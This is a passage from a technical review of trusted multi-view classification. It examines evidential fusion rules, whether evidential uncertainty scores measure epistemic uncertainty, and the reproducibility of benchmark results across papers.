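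As in ECML, the fused uncertainty always lies between the experts' lowest and highest uncertainties, so a conflict between two equally confident experts doesn't raise it, whatever weights the router assigns.

### What the router learns

Yilin Zhang and colleagues compared the router with three simpler ways of weighting the same experts' evidence. The first used each expert's raw uncertainty, the second used uncertainties calibrated on validation data, and the third normalised the strength of the evidence with validation statistics. On average over six datasets, TMUR was 0.91 points more accurate than the best of the three and had a lower calibration error.

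They conclude that rescaling alone doesn't replace a router. The gain is about the same size as that from trust discounting on Scene15, so it is plausible but modest. The comparison would also favour the router if the experts had trained with it and the simpler rules were introduced only afterwards, because the experts would have adapted to the router.

A more direct test correlated experts' average weights with their accuracy within each of four datasets. The correlations were all between 0.74 and 0.86 and averaged 0.776, so the router tends to give more weight to experts that are better overall. Three of the datasets have only three views and so four experts, and with four points, unrelated numbers would exceed a correlation of 0.776 about one time in nine. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the correlation was high in all four datasets.

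For individual items, the correlation between an expert's weight and whether it was correct was only 0.179, so differences in weight account for about 3% of the variation in correctness. This may overstate how well the router chooses an expert for each item, because the calculation pools all the experts, and a router that always favoured the best one would also get a positive correlation.

This fits poorly with the theoretical case for a router, which is that the best weights vary from item to item. On this evidence, the router has mainly learned which experts are good in general, and one fixed weight per expert could express that. The paper does not test TMUR with learned but fixed weights, which would show whether varying the weights by item helps.

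The tests of individual components don't settle it either. Removing the attention layer lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on LandUse, a set of aerial photographs, and by at most half a point on the other seven datasets. Two of the reported effects can't come from the removed component. The paper gives the concentration penalty a weight of zero on Scene15, yet it reports that removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 82.6%. The term for distinct features also has a weight of zero on Handwritten, where removing it reportedly lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. These drops must come from variation between runs or a difference in settings, and similar gaps elsewhere in the comparison may too.

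### Two other approaches to unequal strength

Cai Xu and colleagues proposed strength-adaptive weighting (SAEML) in 2025. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* describes the method as keeping the evidence from each view but adapting the weights so that weaker views can still contribute useful information. Xu and colleagues also introduced a test that multiplies all of a view's features by a random constant. Yilin Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with constants between 0.05 and 0.99, drawing two sets of constants for each dataset.

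TMUR had the highest accuracy in nine of ten comparisons over five datasets. This table sets some of the results beside each method's accuracy on unchanged data:

| Method | Scene15: unchanged | Scene15: rescaled | LandUse: unchanged | LandUse: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 75.8% | 68.8%, 71.2% | 61.0% | 52.8%, 56.9% |
| ECML | 76.0% | 61.3%, 63.4% | 65.9% | 57.6%, 54.7% |
| SAEML | 79.7% | 69.8%, 73.4% | 74.1% | 49.3%, 52.8% |
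| TMUR | 82.9% | 71.4%, 75.0% | 80.5% | 64.0%, 65.2% |

TMUR is more accurate than TMC both before and after the change in scale, but it loses more accuracy on both datasets, so the results don't show that it is less sensitive to scale. SAEML loses more than 20 points on LandUse, even though it was designed for this kind of change.

Some of TMUR's robustness may also come from its normalisation step. If the layer before it only multiplies the features, normalisation cancels any change of scale before the data reach the router or the experts. A constant term in that layer would prevent full cancellation, which may be why accuracy still falls. Adding the same normalisation to TMC would show how much of the difference comes from the router.

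*Beyond Magnitude* (Wei Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach, scale-invariant evidential fusion. Scale invariance in the strict sense means that multiplying a view's evidence by a constant leaves the fused result unchanged. If the constant is the same for every item, it is only a difference in units, and removing it loses nothing. But a rule that ignores each item's total evidence would treat evidence of (0.2, 0.1) from a failing sensor the same as (20, 10) from a working one. It would then need another way to detect the failing sensor, because TMC and ECML use low total evidence to detect it.

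### When one view takes over

A learned weight can also affect how well a view trains. In TMUR's weighted sum, each expert receives a signal from the fused loss in proportion to its weight, so an expert with a weight of 0.05 receives a tenth as much as one with 0.5. The lower-weighted expert therefore improves more slowly, which can lead the router to lower its weight further.

Networks with several inputs tend to become dependent in this way even without a router. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) calls training greedy when it produces a model that relies on only one of its inputs, and suggests that the model will rely on the input it learns from fastest. Slides by the research group GeWu-Lab describe the same loop for attention weights, in which a favoured input gains higher attention scores, its encoder then trains better, and the gap between the inputs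 widens.

Yilin Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Ding, Ma and Zhang that dynamic fusion, in which the weights change from item to item, can worsen this greediness if the weighting rule is poor. An earlier, more encouraging analysis, *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), examined how dynamic weights can make fusion more robust on new data. The two results are probably compatible, since weights that suit trained networks can still be harmful while those networks are learning.

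Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, write that dynamic methods usually assume every input contributes equally at the start. If the model already depends on one input, the weighting can further disadvantage the harder-to-learn input.

TMUR has two safeguards against this. Each expert also learns from its own errors, so even one with almost no weight keeps training, and the concentration penalty limits how much the average weights can favour a few experts. The penalty still allows one expert to have a clearly larger weight, which is sensible when one view is better. But it applies only to averages over a batch of items, and its coefficient was zero on two of the 14 datasets.

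### Views that can only narrow the choice

Even on a common scale, evidence from two views may not mean the same thing, because some views, like the colour-blind observer's, can only narrow the answer to a group of classes. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) calls a view strong if a learner can learn the classes in question from it alone, and weak if a learner can learn only a broader or narrower concept from it. It suggests using a weak view to break ties when two strong views disagree.

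In *Multi-view Random-set Learning*, Mengchi Zuo and colleagues let a view assign mass to pairs of classes. In their example, a text could express a neutral mood or fear, and the accompanying image could show surprise or fear. If each network has to pick one emotion, the text may support "neutral" and the image "surprise". If each network can assign mass to its pair instead, the two pairs have only fear in common.

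MRSL uses the full form of Dempster's rule, which multiplies two masses and assigns the product to the classes their sets have in common. Suppose observer A assigns 0.9 to "red" and 0.1 to "green", while colour-blind observer B assigns everything to "red or green". B's set includes both of A's classes, so there is no conflict to discard and A's opinion stays the same.

Modelling every possible set of classes would take a lot of computation, so in a ten-class problem MRSL keeps the ten single classes and adds at most ten pairs of classes for each view. It chooses the pairs that overlap most in that view's features. To measure the overlap between two classes, it matches training items of one class with nearby items of the other, limiting how much any item can count, and takes the share it can match.

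MRSL can't directly represent a group of more than two classes. An eye-movement signal that shows only that sleep is non-REM would have to divide its mass among three pairs of stages. When there are more than two classes, MRSL also has no set that contains them all, so a view can't leave its mass uncommitted as it can in TMC.

Zuo and colleagues first tested MRSL on artificial data in which one view couldn't separate classes 2 and 3 and the other couldn't separate classes 1 and 2. MRSL reached 95.2% accuracy, and an earlier method, CCML, reached 91.0%. CCML splits the evidence into a part that the views share and a part on which they differ, and averages the differing part (*Dynamic Evidence Decoupling for Trusted Multi-view Learning*, 2024). HOVQ, which can represent groups of classes but converts them to single classes before fusion, reached 90.1%. It fell behind MRSL only on class 2, which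 neither view could identify alone. HOVQ scored 76.3% on that class and MRSL scored 91.5%. When both views could separate all the classes, the three methods were within 0.3 points of each other.

On real data, the pairs themselves add little:

| Version | Scene15 | Prokaryotic | Caltech-6V | Leaves100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSL | 82.50% | 91.53% | 95.90% | 99.75% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 82.34% | 90.99% | 95.65% | 99.50% |
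| Single classes only | 82.32% | 91.35% | 95.40% | 99.56% |
| Averaging instead of Dempster's rule | 79.96% | 90.09% | 95.69% | 98.44% |

Without pairs, MRSL loses between 0.2 and 0.5 points, which is less than the usual variation between runs on most of these datasets. On Prokaryotic, a dataset of 551 microbial species, the difference is one prediction over all five runs.

When mass is assigned only to single classes, none is left uncommitted, and Dempster's rule reduces to multiplying the views' class probabilities and rescaling the result. This simple version beat every comparison method on Scene15, the best of which scored 79.7%. Most of MRSL's lead there must therefore come from how it trains and multiplies the probabilities. The artificial data remain the best evidence that assigning mass to pairs of classes helps.

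## Does the uncertainty score measure what the model does not know?

Most of the fusion rules above give a view less influence when its uncertainty mass is high. That makes sense only if the mass measures a lack of knowledge about the input rather than randomness in the outcome. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance, but only the newcomer would learn much from more tosses. Statisticians call the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty and the randomness of the toss aleatoric uncertainty. Evidential deep learning uses the uncertainty mass to measure epistemic uncertainty.

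### How training sets the amount of evidence

The network learns to output whatever "evidence" values lower its training loss. These values aren't counts of relevant observations, as the word suggests, and they measure what the model knows only if doing so minimizes the loss.

One part of the loss is an ordinary classification loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists three versions, based on squared error, cross-entropy and the likelihood of the label. TMC uses the cross-entropy version.

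The other part of the loss is the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir explain in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) why the first part isn't enough. Suppose a pattern nearly always indicates one class but occasionally appears in another. Producing less evidence for this pattern would lower the loss on the few exceptions but raise it on the many normal items, so the total loss may rise. The penalty pushes the network towards an "I do not know" state on the exceptions. Its weight grows gradually during training, because a strong penalty at the start could drive the evidence to zero on items the network might later learn to classify.

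Developers' choices of the final weight differ widely. *probly* (2026), on a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, gives a weight of 1.0 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.01 for the much larger ImageNet. The function that turns a raw score z into evidence also varies. TMC keeps positive scores as they are, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses log(1 + exp(z)), and *probly* uses exp(z). A raw score of 5 becomes about 5 units of evidence under the first two functions and about 148 under the third. Training can adjust the raw scores to compensate on familiar inputs, but not on inputs unlike any in the training data.

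### Why a lower loss does not require honest uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that this kind of training does not push a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. An ordinary classifier can learn probabilities from how often each label occurs, but there are no corresponding observations of how certain it should be.

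Without the penalty, minimising the loss always pushes the model towards complete certainty. Suppose ten tosses of a coin gave seven heads. Dirichlet parameters of (7, 3) have an average loss of 0.664 per toss, and (70, 30) have 0.616. As the parameters grow in the same ratio, the loss falls towards 0.611, even though the data have not changed. This happens because the loss is averaged over the Dirichlet distribution and cross-entropy is convex, so spreading belief over several probabilities gives a higher loss than placing it all on their mean. The result would be the same with seven thousand heads in ten thousand tosses.

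The penalty prevents this collapse, but Bengs and colleagues object that the penalty's weight then determines the uncertainty. A Bayesian prior also limits certainty, but it enters once and matters less as data accumulate, whereas the evidential penalty applies to every training item and so grows with the data.

The simulation supports only part of this argument. It computes the entropy of the best distribution over a coin's chance of heads, on a scale from 0 for a single value to 9.97 for a flat distribution. With a fair coin and a penalty weight of 0.1, entropy fell from 7.4 after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. With a weight of 10, it fell from 9.96 to 4.87. A larger weight keeps the entropy higher, but it still falls as tosses accumulate. Multiplying both the weight and the number of tosses by 100 leaves the entropy at 6.53, as expected if the penalty is applied once to the whole dataset.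 If it were applied to every toss, the number of tosses would affect the entropy only by changing the observed share of heads.

The proofs of two of the three theorems also need correction, because they treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0 when it is −∞, as Shen, Ryu and colleagues point out in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They say one theorem fails once this is corrected, while a stronger version of the other follows from their own analysis. The result for training without a penalty still holds.

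### Uncertainty that more data does not reduce

Shen and colleagues derive what a network would learn with unlimited data if training reached the lowest possible loss. Their formula for cross-entropy covers a penalty on all evidence, including evidence for the correct class. If η(k) is the true probability of class k for an input and λ is the penalty weight, the best Dirichlet parameters are

α(k) = 1 + η(k) ÷ λ.

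The total evidence is therefore 1 ÷ λ, regardless of the number of training items or how hard the input is to classify. The next table applies the formula to ten classes. The last column gives Xu and colleagues' conflict score for two views that each put all their evidence on a different class.

| Penalty weight λ | Total evidence | Uncertainty mass | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.0008 |
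| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The views disagree completely in every row, but how much discounted belief fusion would discount them depends on λ, a training constant. With λ = 1, it would hardly discount them, and with λ = 0.0001, it would discard nearly everything.

Shen and colleagues also tested the prediction by training evidential networks on different amounts of data. Accuracy on held-out images rose with more data, but average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The networks' estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although the randomness in the labels is a property of the data and does not depend on λ.

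The formula doesn't apply directly to TMC, because TMC's penalty leaves out the correct class. But we can still work out where the loss is lowest for two simple inputs, assuming two classes and a penalty weight of 1. If an input always has the same label, nothing limits the evidence, so the uncertainty mass approaches zero as training continues. If an input has each label half the time, the loss is lowest at about 0.33 units of evidence per class, which gives an uncertainty mass of 0.75.

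More training items change neither result. A network trained on the ambiguous input ten thousand times could estimate that input's class probabilities very accurately and would still give it an uncertainty mass of 0.75. TMC's score therefore mixes ambiguity with ignorance. This may be acceptable for choosing which answers a person should check, since ambiguous items cause errors too.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues propose a more direct check. If an ordinary network were retrained on many newly drawn training sets, the spread of its predictions would show how much they depend on the particular training data. An evidential network should predict a similar spread from one training run.

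Jürgens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two classes and one input feature, retraining the ordinary network 100 times for each of three sample sizes from 100 to 1,000. With TMC's type of averaged loss and no penalty, the evidential network's 95% intervals were far too narrow. Adding a penalty widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 didn't bring them much closer to the reference. The researchers describe the penalty as fixing an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole.

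The reference in this comparison depends on the choice of network and training procedure, so Jürgens and colleagues don't treat it as the true epistemic uncertainty. Retrained networks may also share a bias and give the same wrong answer.

### What the score can still rank

Many uses of uncertainty need only a ranking. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, for example, requires only that they usually score higher than familiar ones, even if the scores mean nothing by themselves. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential methods do well at that task. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* defends high uncertainty away from the training data as a deliberate choice.

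In Shen and colleagues' tests, epistemic uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from the usual test images well in some cases and poorly in others. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the 2018 evidential method and for a "distilled ensemble", a single network trained to imitate 100 separately trained ones.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10: evidential | CIFAR-10: ensemble | CIFAR-100: evidential | CIFAR-100: ensemble |
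|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 96.2 | 95.8 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| Clothing | 90.3 | 92.7 | 74.8 | 79.6 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 86.3 | 89.0 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
| Corrupted test images | 98.7 | 95.7 | 50.5 | 68.4 |

The evidential score ranks unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble does with ten classes, but it doesn't separate corrupted images from clean ones with 100 classes. Shen and colleagues corrupted the images by blurring them, rearranging pixels and changing contrast, so they resemble what a multi-view classifier would receive from a faulty camera. These are single-view tests, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a noisy view will produce high uncertainty.

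A good ranking also isn't enough for fusion, because the views' evidence may still be on different scales. Shen and colleagues tested penalty weights (λ) from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and detection of unfamiliar images improved as the weight got smaller. By their formula, the smallest weight corresponds to an uncertainty mass of 0.001 on familiar images. Tuning λ for detection therefore also makes each view look nearly certain on familiar images.

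Other results suggest that much of the original theory is unnecessary for ranking inputs by uncertainty. Shen and colleagues replaced the loss with a simple squared error that pulls the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters towards fixed targets, and the networks detected unfamiliar data about as well as before. They conclude that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar data but do not measure epistemic uncertainty. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) treats the penalty as an optional adjustment to the network's outputs and compares versions with and without it. Such revisions keep the useful score but drop the claim that it represents a Bayesian state of knowledge.

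### Retraining the model

According to Shen and colleagues, the uncertainty is constant because a single trained network contains no information about how other training runs would have turned out. An ensemble addresses this problem by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ.

Their version, Bootstrap Distillation, trains 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The final network is as fast to use as any other, but producing it requires 100 extra training runs. In their tests, its epistemic uncertainty did fall as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, it also detected three of the four kinds of unfamiliar image slightly better than the 2018 evidential method, with AUROC between 89.6% and 98.2%.

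Some methods that imitate an ensemble with less computation do not work. S2D, for example, creates variation by randomly switching off parts of one network. On CIFAR-100, it scored 31.6% for corrupted images, which means it usually assigned them less uncertainty than clean ones.

Ensembles are not guaranteed in general to measure what the model does not know. Shen and colleagues do not prove that the uncertainty vanishes with enough data, which they leave to future work, and such a proof would cover only inputs like those in the training set. When views conflict in a way that the training set did not include, the networks may disagree, because training did not determine their answers, but they may also agree. For example, if every network uses Dempster's rule, a confident majority of views can outweigh the correct view in all 100 networks.

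The problem is worse if each view has its own ensemble. The networks for a misaligned view may all classify it correctly, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty for each view would not reveal the conflict between views.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores of all possible inputs as jointly normally distributed. A function called a kernel specifies how strongly the scores of any two inputs correlate. Observing one input therefore reduces the uncertainty about the scores of similar inputs.

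Suppose scores have a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and we observe one input n times with noise of variance 1. For a new input whose score has a correlation of c with the observed one, the remaining variance is

1 − c²·n ÷ (n + 1).

For the same input (c = 1), ten observations leave a variance of 0.09 and a thousand leave 0.001. For an unrelated input (c = 0), the variance stays at 1 however many observations there are. Uncertainty therefore falls near the data and stays high elsewhere, as the evidential score was supposed to do. The formula is exact if the kernel and the noise model are right, but a poor kernel can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Classification also requires approximations, because class labels aren't normally distributed.

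One way to combine several views is to fit a Gaussian process to each and multiply the resulting normal distributions, but this has the same difficulty with conflict. The inverses of the variances add up, so adding a view can only lower the uncertainty, as with Dempster's rule. For example, two views with variances of 0.05 give a fused variance of 0.025 whether or not their predicted scores agree.

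A single process over all the views can do better if its kernel multiplies the correlations from the separate views. For the food review that pairs a photograph of a burger with a text about a sauce, no training item has both a similar photograph and a similar text, so the product of the correlations is close to zero for every training item and the variance stays near 1. However, one broken sensor can raise the variance for an entire item in the same way, even when the other views would have been enough to classify it.

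### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single class, with a coverage guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. To use it with any fusion rule, one sets aside n labelled calibration items and scores each by one minus the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The scores are sorted in ascending order, and the threshold for 90% coverage is the score at position 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up. For a new item, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

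The set then contains the correct class with at least 90% probability, provided that the new item and the calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds even if the probabilities come from a badly overconfident network. But the guarantee is an average over items, and it fails if the new items include a type of conflict that the calibration data lack. If one new item in ten has such a conflict, the guarantee drops to 81% across all new items, and there is no guarantee for the conflicting items alone.

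A user may still be able to treat an empty set as a warning. Suppose the classifier was confident and correct on most calibration items, so that a class needs a probability of at least 0.90 to enter the set. Dempster's rule gave "safe" a probability of 0.68 for the captain, the dolphin and the polar bear, so neither class qualifies and the set is empty. With the dolphin and four identical polar bears, however, "safe" has a probability of 0.92, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

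Adding conflicting items to the calibration data restores average coverage but not necessarily coverage of those items. If they make up 5% of the data, the prediction sets can miss the correct class on every one of them and still reach 90% overall by covering 94.7% of the rest. It is better to calibrate separately on items whose views favour different classes, which can be identified without their labels. This gives a 90% guarantee within the group, but only as long as the mix of causes behind the disagreements stays the same. If the calibration disagreements came mostly from noise and a later fault starts pairing views from different objects, exchangeability fails within the group too.

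## What do the benchmarks show, and do the results repeat?

Trained networks produce the opinions that a fusion rule combines, so only experiments can show how often a better rule leads to a better answer. Most researchers in this field use the same six datasets, so readers can compare one method's results across several papers.

### Six small datasets

The test sizes below are those of Lu and colleagues, who train on 80% of each dataset and test on the rest.

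| Dataset | Items | Classes | Views (numbers per view) | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 2,000 digits | 10 | six descriptions of one image (6 to 240) | 400 |
| Scene15 | 4,485 photographs | 15 | layout (20), edge directions (59), texture (40) | 897 |
| PIE | 680 face photographs | 68 | brightness (484), texture (256), Gabor filters (279) | 136 |
| HMDB | 6,718 video clips | 51 | edge directions (1,000), motion boundaries (1,000) | 1,344 |
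| CUB | 600 birds | 10 | photograph (1,024), text (300) | 120 |
| Caltech101 | 8,677 photographs | 101 | features from two image networks (4,096 each) | 1,736 |

The classifiers receive lists of numbers that other software extracted beforehand, rather than raw photographs or clips. This keeps training fast but leaves out much of what a real system has to learn. Only CUB combines two kinds of source, pictures and text. In the other five datasets, all the views come from the same image or clip, so none of them resembles the data from a car with a camera and a lidar.

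The test sets are also small. Each photograph in PIE accounts for 0.74 percentage points of accuracy and each bird in CUB for 0.83, so a lead of a point or two on either may reflect a difference of only a couple of items.

A dataset's name doesn't always identify which data were used. In these benchmarks, CUB means the first 10 of 200 bird species. Xu and colleagues write that they use the first 10 categories of Caltech101, but their summary table lists all 101. In *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, Yilin Zhang and colleagues use a version of Caltech101 with 2,908 images in 10 classes, on which TMC reaches 99.5% accuracy. Lu and colleagues got 94.3% on the 101-class version. Both results are for TMC, so the method doesn't explain the difference.

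### How the tests create conflict

Xu and colleagues train on ordinary items and then alter some of the test items. They either add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to an item's features, which makes a noisy view, or change one randomly chosen view so that it belongs to a different class from the item's label, which makes a misaligned view. Duan and colleagues object that real training data would contain conflicts too, and they put conflicting items into both the training and test sets.

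Adding noise to extracted features only roughly simulates a faulty sensor. Mud on a lens changes the image and, through it, the features, probably many of them together, while added noise changes each feature independently. The same amount of noise also affects datasets differently, since a standard deviation of 1 swamps features between 0 and 1 but hardly affects features in the hundreds.

Swapped views cause another problem on CUB, HMDB and Caltech101, which have only two views each. Suppose the picture shows a gull, the text describes a wren, and the tester swapped one of them at random. If both views are clean, nothing in the item shows which one is original, so no fusion rule can be right on more than about half of such items. A sensible classifier would report high uncertainty, but accuracy doesn't measure that.

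With three or more views, the unswapped views can outvote the swapped one, and the label always matches them. The test therefore rewards a classifier for following the majority. It doesn't deliberately include cases like the dolphin example, where the minority view was correct.

### ECML on conflicting items

Xu and colleagues ran each method ten times. The strongest competitor on every dataset was TMDL-OA, an evidential method from 2022.

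| Dataset | Views | ECML, ordinary | TMDL-OA, ordinary | ECML, conflicting | TMDL-OA, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 6 | 99.40% | 99.25% | 94.40% | 93.05% |
| Scene15 | 3 | 76.19% | 75.57% | 56.97% | 48.42% |
| PIE | 3 | 94.71% | 92.33% | 84.00% | 68.16% |
| HMDB | 2 | 90.84% | 88.20% | 70.84% | 67.62% |
| CUB | 2 | 98.50% | 95.43% | 76.50% | 74.43% |
| Caltech101 | 2 | 95.36% | 94.63% | 92.36% | 90.63% |

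ECML leads on every dataset when views conflict, but it was already ahead on ordinary items, so the change in its lead shows whether it handles conflict better. The lead grows from 2.4 points to 15.8 on PIE and from 0.6 to 8.6 on Scene15. (The paper reports the PIE gain as 23.24%, which is the relative improvement.) On the three datasets with two views, the lead changes by about a point at most, and on CUB it shrinks. This roughly fits the idea that ECML helps mainly when intact views outnumber a bad one, although Handwritten has six views and shows a gain of only 1.2 points.

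The gap between ECML and TMC is wider still, at 22 points on PIE and 15 on Scene15. The two methods differ in their training penalty as well as their fusion rule, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of replacing Dempster's rule with averaging.

Some of the figures are odd. Xu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.02 for ECML on the ordinary PIE items. A single extra error in one of ten runs would give at least 0.04, even if the test set held all 680 photographs, so 0.02 can't be an ordinary standard deviation in percentage points. Four of ECML's six drops from ordinary to conflicting items are whole numbers of points (3, 5, 20 and 22), which is also unusual for averages over ten runs. The main paper doesn't explain either oddity or give the share of items altered for the comparison. I wouldn't reject the ranking over this, but it makes independent reruns more important than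 usual.

### TF and ETF on ordinary items

Lu and colleagues measure accuracy on ordinary test items, where any conflict comes from the views themselves. They also add noise of increasing strength and report that TF and ETF stay ahead of the other methods, but their experiments include no swapped views. These are their average accuracies over ten runs:

| Dataset | TMC | ECML | TF | ETMC | ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
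| Handwritten | 99.63% | 99.57% | 99.68% | 99.75% | 99.98% |
| Scene15 | 73.99% | 64.34% | 77.83% | 78.41% | 82.01% |
| PIE | 87.43% | 91.40% | 93.31% | 91.69% | 94.63% |
| HMDB | 73.30% | 72.90% | 74.35% | 74.01% | 75.55% |
| CUB | 92.50% | 92.58% | 93.33% | 93.67% | 94.08% |
| Caltech101 | 94.30% | 94.25% | 95.26% | 94.41% | 95.07% |

TF beats TMC on all six datasets, by 2.1 points on average, and ETF beats ETMC on all six by 1.6. This consistency is more persuasive than any single gap, because some gaps amount to very few images. TF's 5.9-point lead on PIE is eight photographs, and ETF's lead on CUB is half an image. The ablation showed that most of the gain on Scene15 came from the staged training, not from discounting.

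The appendix also reports AUROC for detecting errors. TF scores higher than TMC on five datasets, with the largest gain on PIE (95.9% against 90.2%). TF's score falls to 53.5% on CUB, close to chance, though the standard deviation of 14 points makes that figure very imprecise. ETF scores higher than ETMC on four datasets and lower on PIE and CUB.

ETF's AUROC of 99.90% on Handwritten is based on a single error, since an accuracy of 99.98% over ten runs of 400 digits means one wrong answer in 4,000. AUROC is undefined for a run without errors, so it can be calculated for only one of the ten runs. The reported average and spread match what one would get by entering 100% for the other nine runs and 99% for that one.

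A larger experiment used Food101, which has 61,127 training items and 22,716 test items, each with an image and a text, in 101 classes of food. Here Lu and colleagues trained the image and text encoders along with the classifiers, which is much closer to how engineers build such systems today. Over three runs, TMC reached 92.35% accuracy, ECML 92.53%, TF 92.79% and ETF 93.09%. ETF's lead over TMC is probably real but small, at 0.74 points, or about 170 test items. ETF also uses the pseudo-view, which TMC lacks. Its lead over ETMC, which uses the pseudo-view too, is 0.60 points.

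### Agreement between views is not correctness

Lu and colleagues argue that a reliable prediction should be accurate and should also have the support of most views. They measure this support in two ways. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic from 1971 for comparing human raters, is

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of pairs of views that predict the same class, averaged over the test items. Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the views predict each class. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

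The formula doesn't contain the true class. If training changed the dolphin's opinion to "safe", all three observers would agree but be wrong. Copying one view several times would also give a kappa of 1, although the copies add no information.

Kappa is more useful as a measure of how much conflict a dataset contains. For TMC it is 0.94 on Caltech101 and 0.23 on PIE, so the ordinary Caltech101 items hardly test conflict. On Food101 it is between −0.04 and 0.05 for every method, even though the fused answers are about 93% accurate. Two views that were each usually right would agree far more often. The most likely explanation is that one view learned very little and the fused answers depend almost entirely on the other. If so, there was little useful disagreement for a fusion rule to resolve, which may be why all the methods score within a point of one another.

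The second measure, Multi-View Agreement with Ground Truth (MVAGT), does use the true class. It is the share of test items on which more than half of the views predict the correct class:

| Dataset | TMC | ECML | TF | ETMC | ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 81.58% | 74.08% | 88.97% | 98.10% | 98.53% |
| Scene15 | 51.42% | 41.91% | 60.41% | 73.75% | 79.18% |
| PIE | 51.54% | 78.46% | 80.59% | 75.15% | 90.37% |
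| HMDB | 50.37% | 50.95% | 52.47% | 8.45% | 71.43% |
| CUB | 43.25% | 48.58% | 54.33% | 91.08% | 91.17% |
| Caltech101 | 90.27% | 91.05% | 92.01% | 92.41% | 94.47% |

Lu and colleagues describe MVAGT as a test of how well a model handles conflict, but its formula doesn't include the fused answer. On the *Titanic*, trust discounting gave the correct answer because it followed the dolphin against the other two, yet that item would score zero on MVAGT. On PIE, TMC's fused answer was right for 87% of the photographs, while a majority of its views were right for only 52%. Fusion therefore found the right answer without a correct majority on at least 36% of the photographs, which one could reasonably call good handling of conflict.

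The threshold also changes with the number of views. With two views, both have to be right. ETMC and ETF seem to count the pseudo-view as a third, so only two of the three have to be right. This would explain why ETMC scores 91% on CUB when TMC scores 43%. The columns with and without a pseudo-view are therefore not comparable.

The most striking result is ETMC's on HMDB, where most of its views were correct on only 8.45% of the clips, yet its fused accuracy was 74.01%. Presumably the pseudo-view supplied most of the correct answers while the separate views were mostly wrong. ETF raised MVAGT by 63 points and accuracy by 1.5 points.

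That could still matter in use, because if every view can classify well, the system should cope better when one of them fails. Removing or corrupting a view and measuring the fused accuracy would test this more directly. Discounting never changes a view's top class, so any improvement in either measure comes from training. On Scene15, the staged training alone raised kappa from 0.30 to 0.37, and adding discounting raised it to 0.39.

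### The same methods in other papers

Lu and colleagues reran ECML from its published code, and Yilin Zhang and colleagues reran TMC, ETMC, ECML and ETF. In this table, ECML's own paper is by Xu and colleagues, and ETF's is by Lu and colleagues.

| Method and dataset | Xu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Yilin Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMC, Scene15 | 67.71% | 73.99% | 75.76% |
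| ETMC, Scene15 | – | 78.41% | 78.10% |
| ECML, Scene15 | 76.19% | 64.34% | 76.03% |
| ETF, Scene15 | – | 82.01% | 68.21% |
| TMC, HMDB | 65.17% | 73.30% | – |
| ECML, HMDB | 90.84% | 72.90% | – |
| ECML, PIE | 94.71% | 91.40% | 95.29% |
| ETF, PIE | – | 94.63% | 95.59% |
| ECML, CUB | 98.50% | 92.58% | 93.00% |
| ETF, CUB | – | 94.08% | 92.33% |

Some of these gaps are larger than any improvement the papers claim and reverse the rankings. On HMDB, ECML leads TMC by 26 points in the ECML paper but trails by 0.4 points in the rerun. On Scene15, ETF leads ETMC by 3.6 points in the ETF paper but trails by 9.9 points in the rerun.

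Differences in the data are unlikely to explain this on Scene15. All three papers list 4,485 images and views with 20, 59 and 40 dimensions. TMC and ETMC also each score about the same in both reruns, which wouldn't happen if one team had much harder features or test images.

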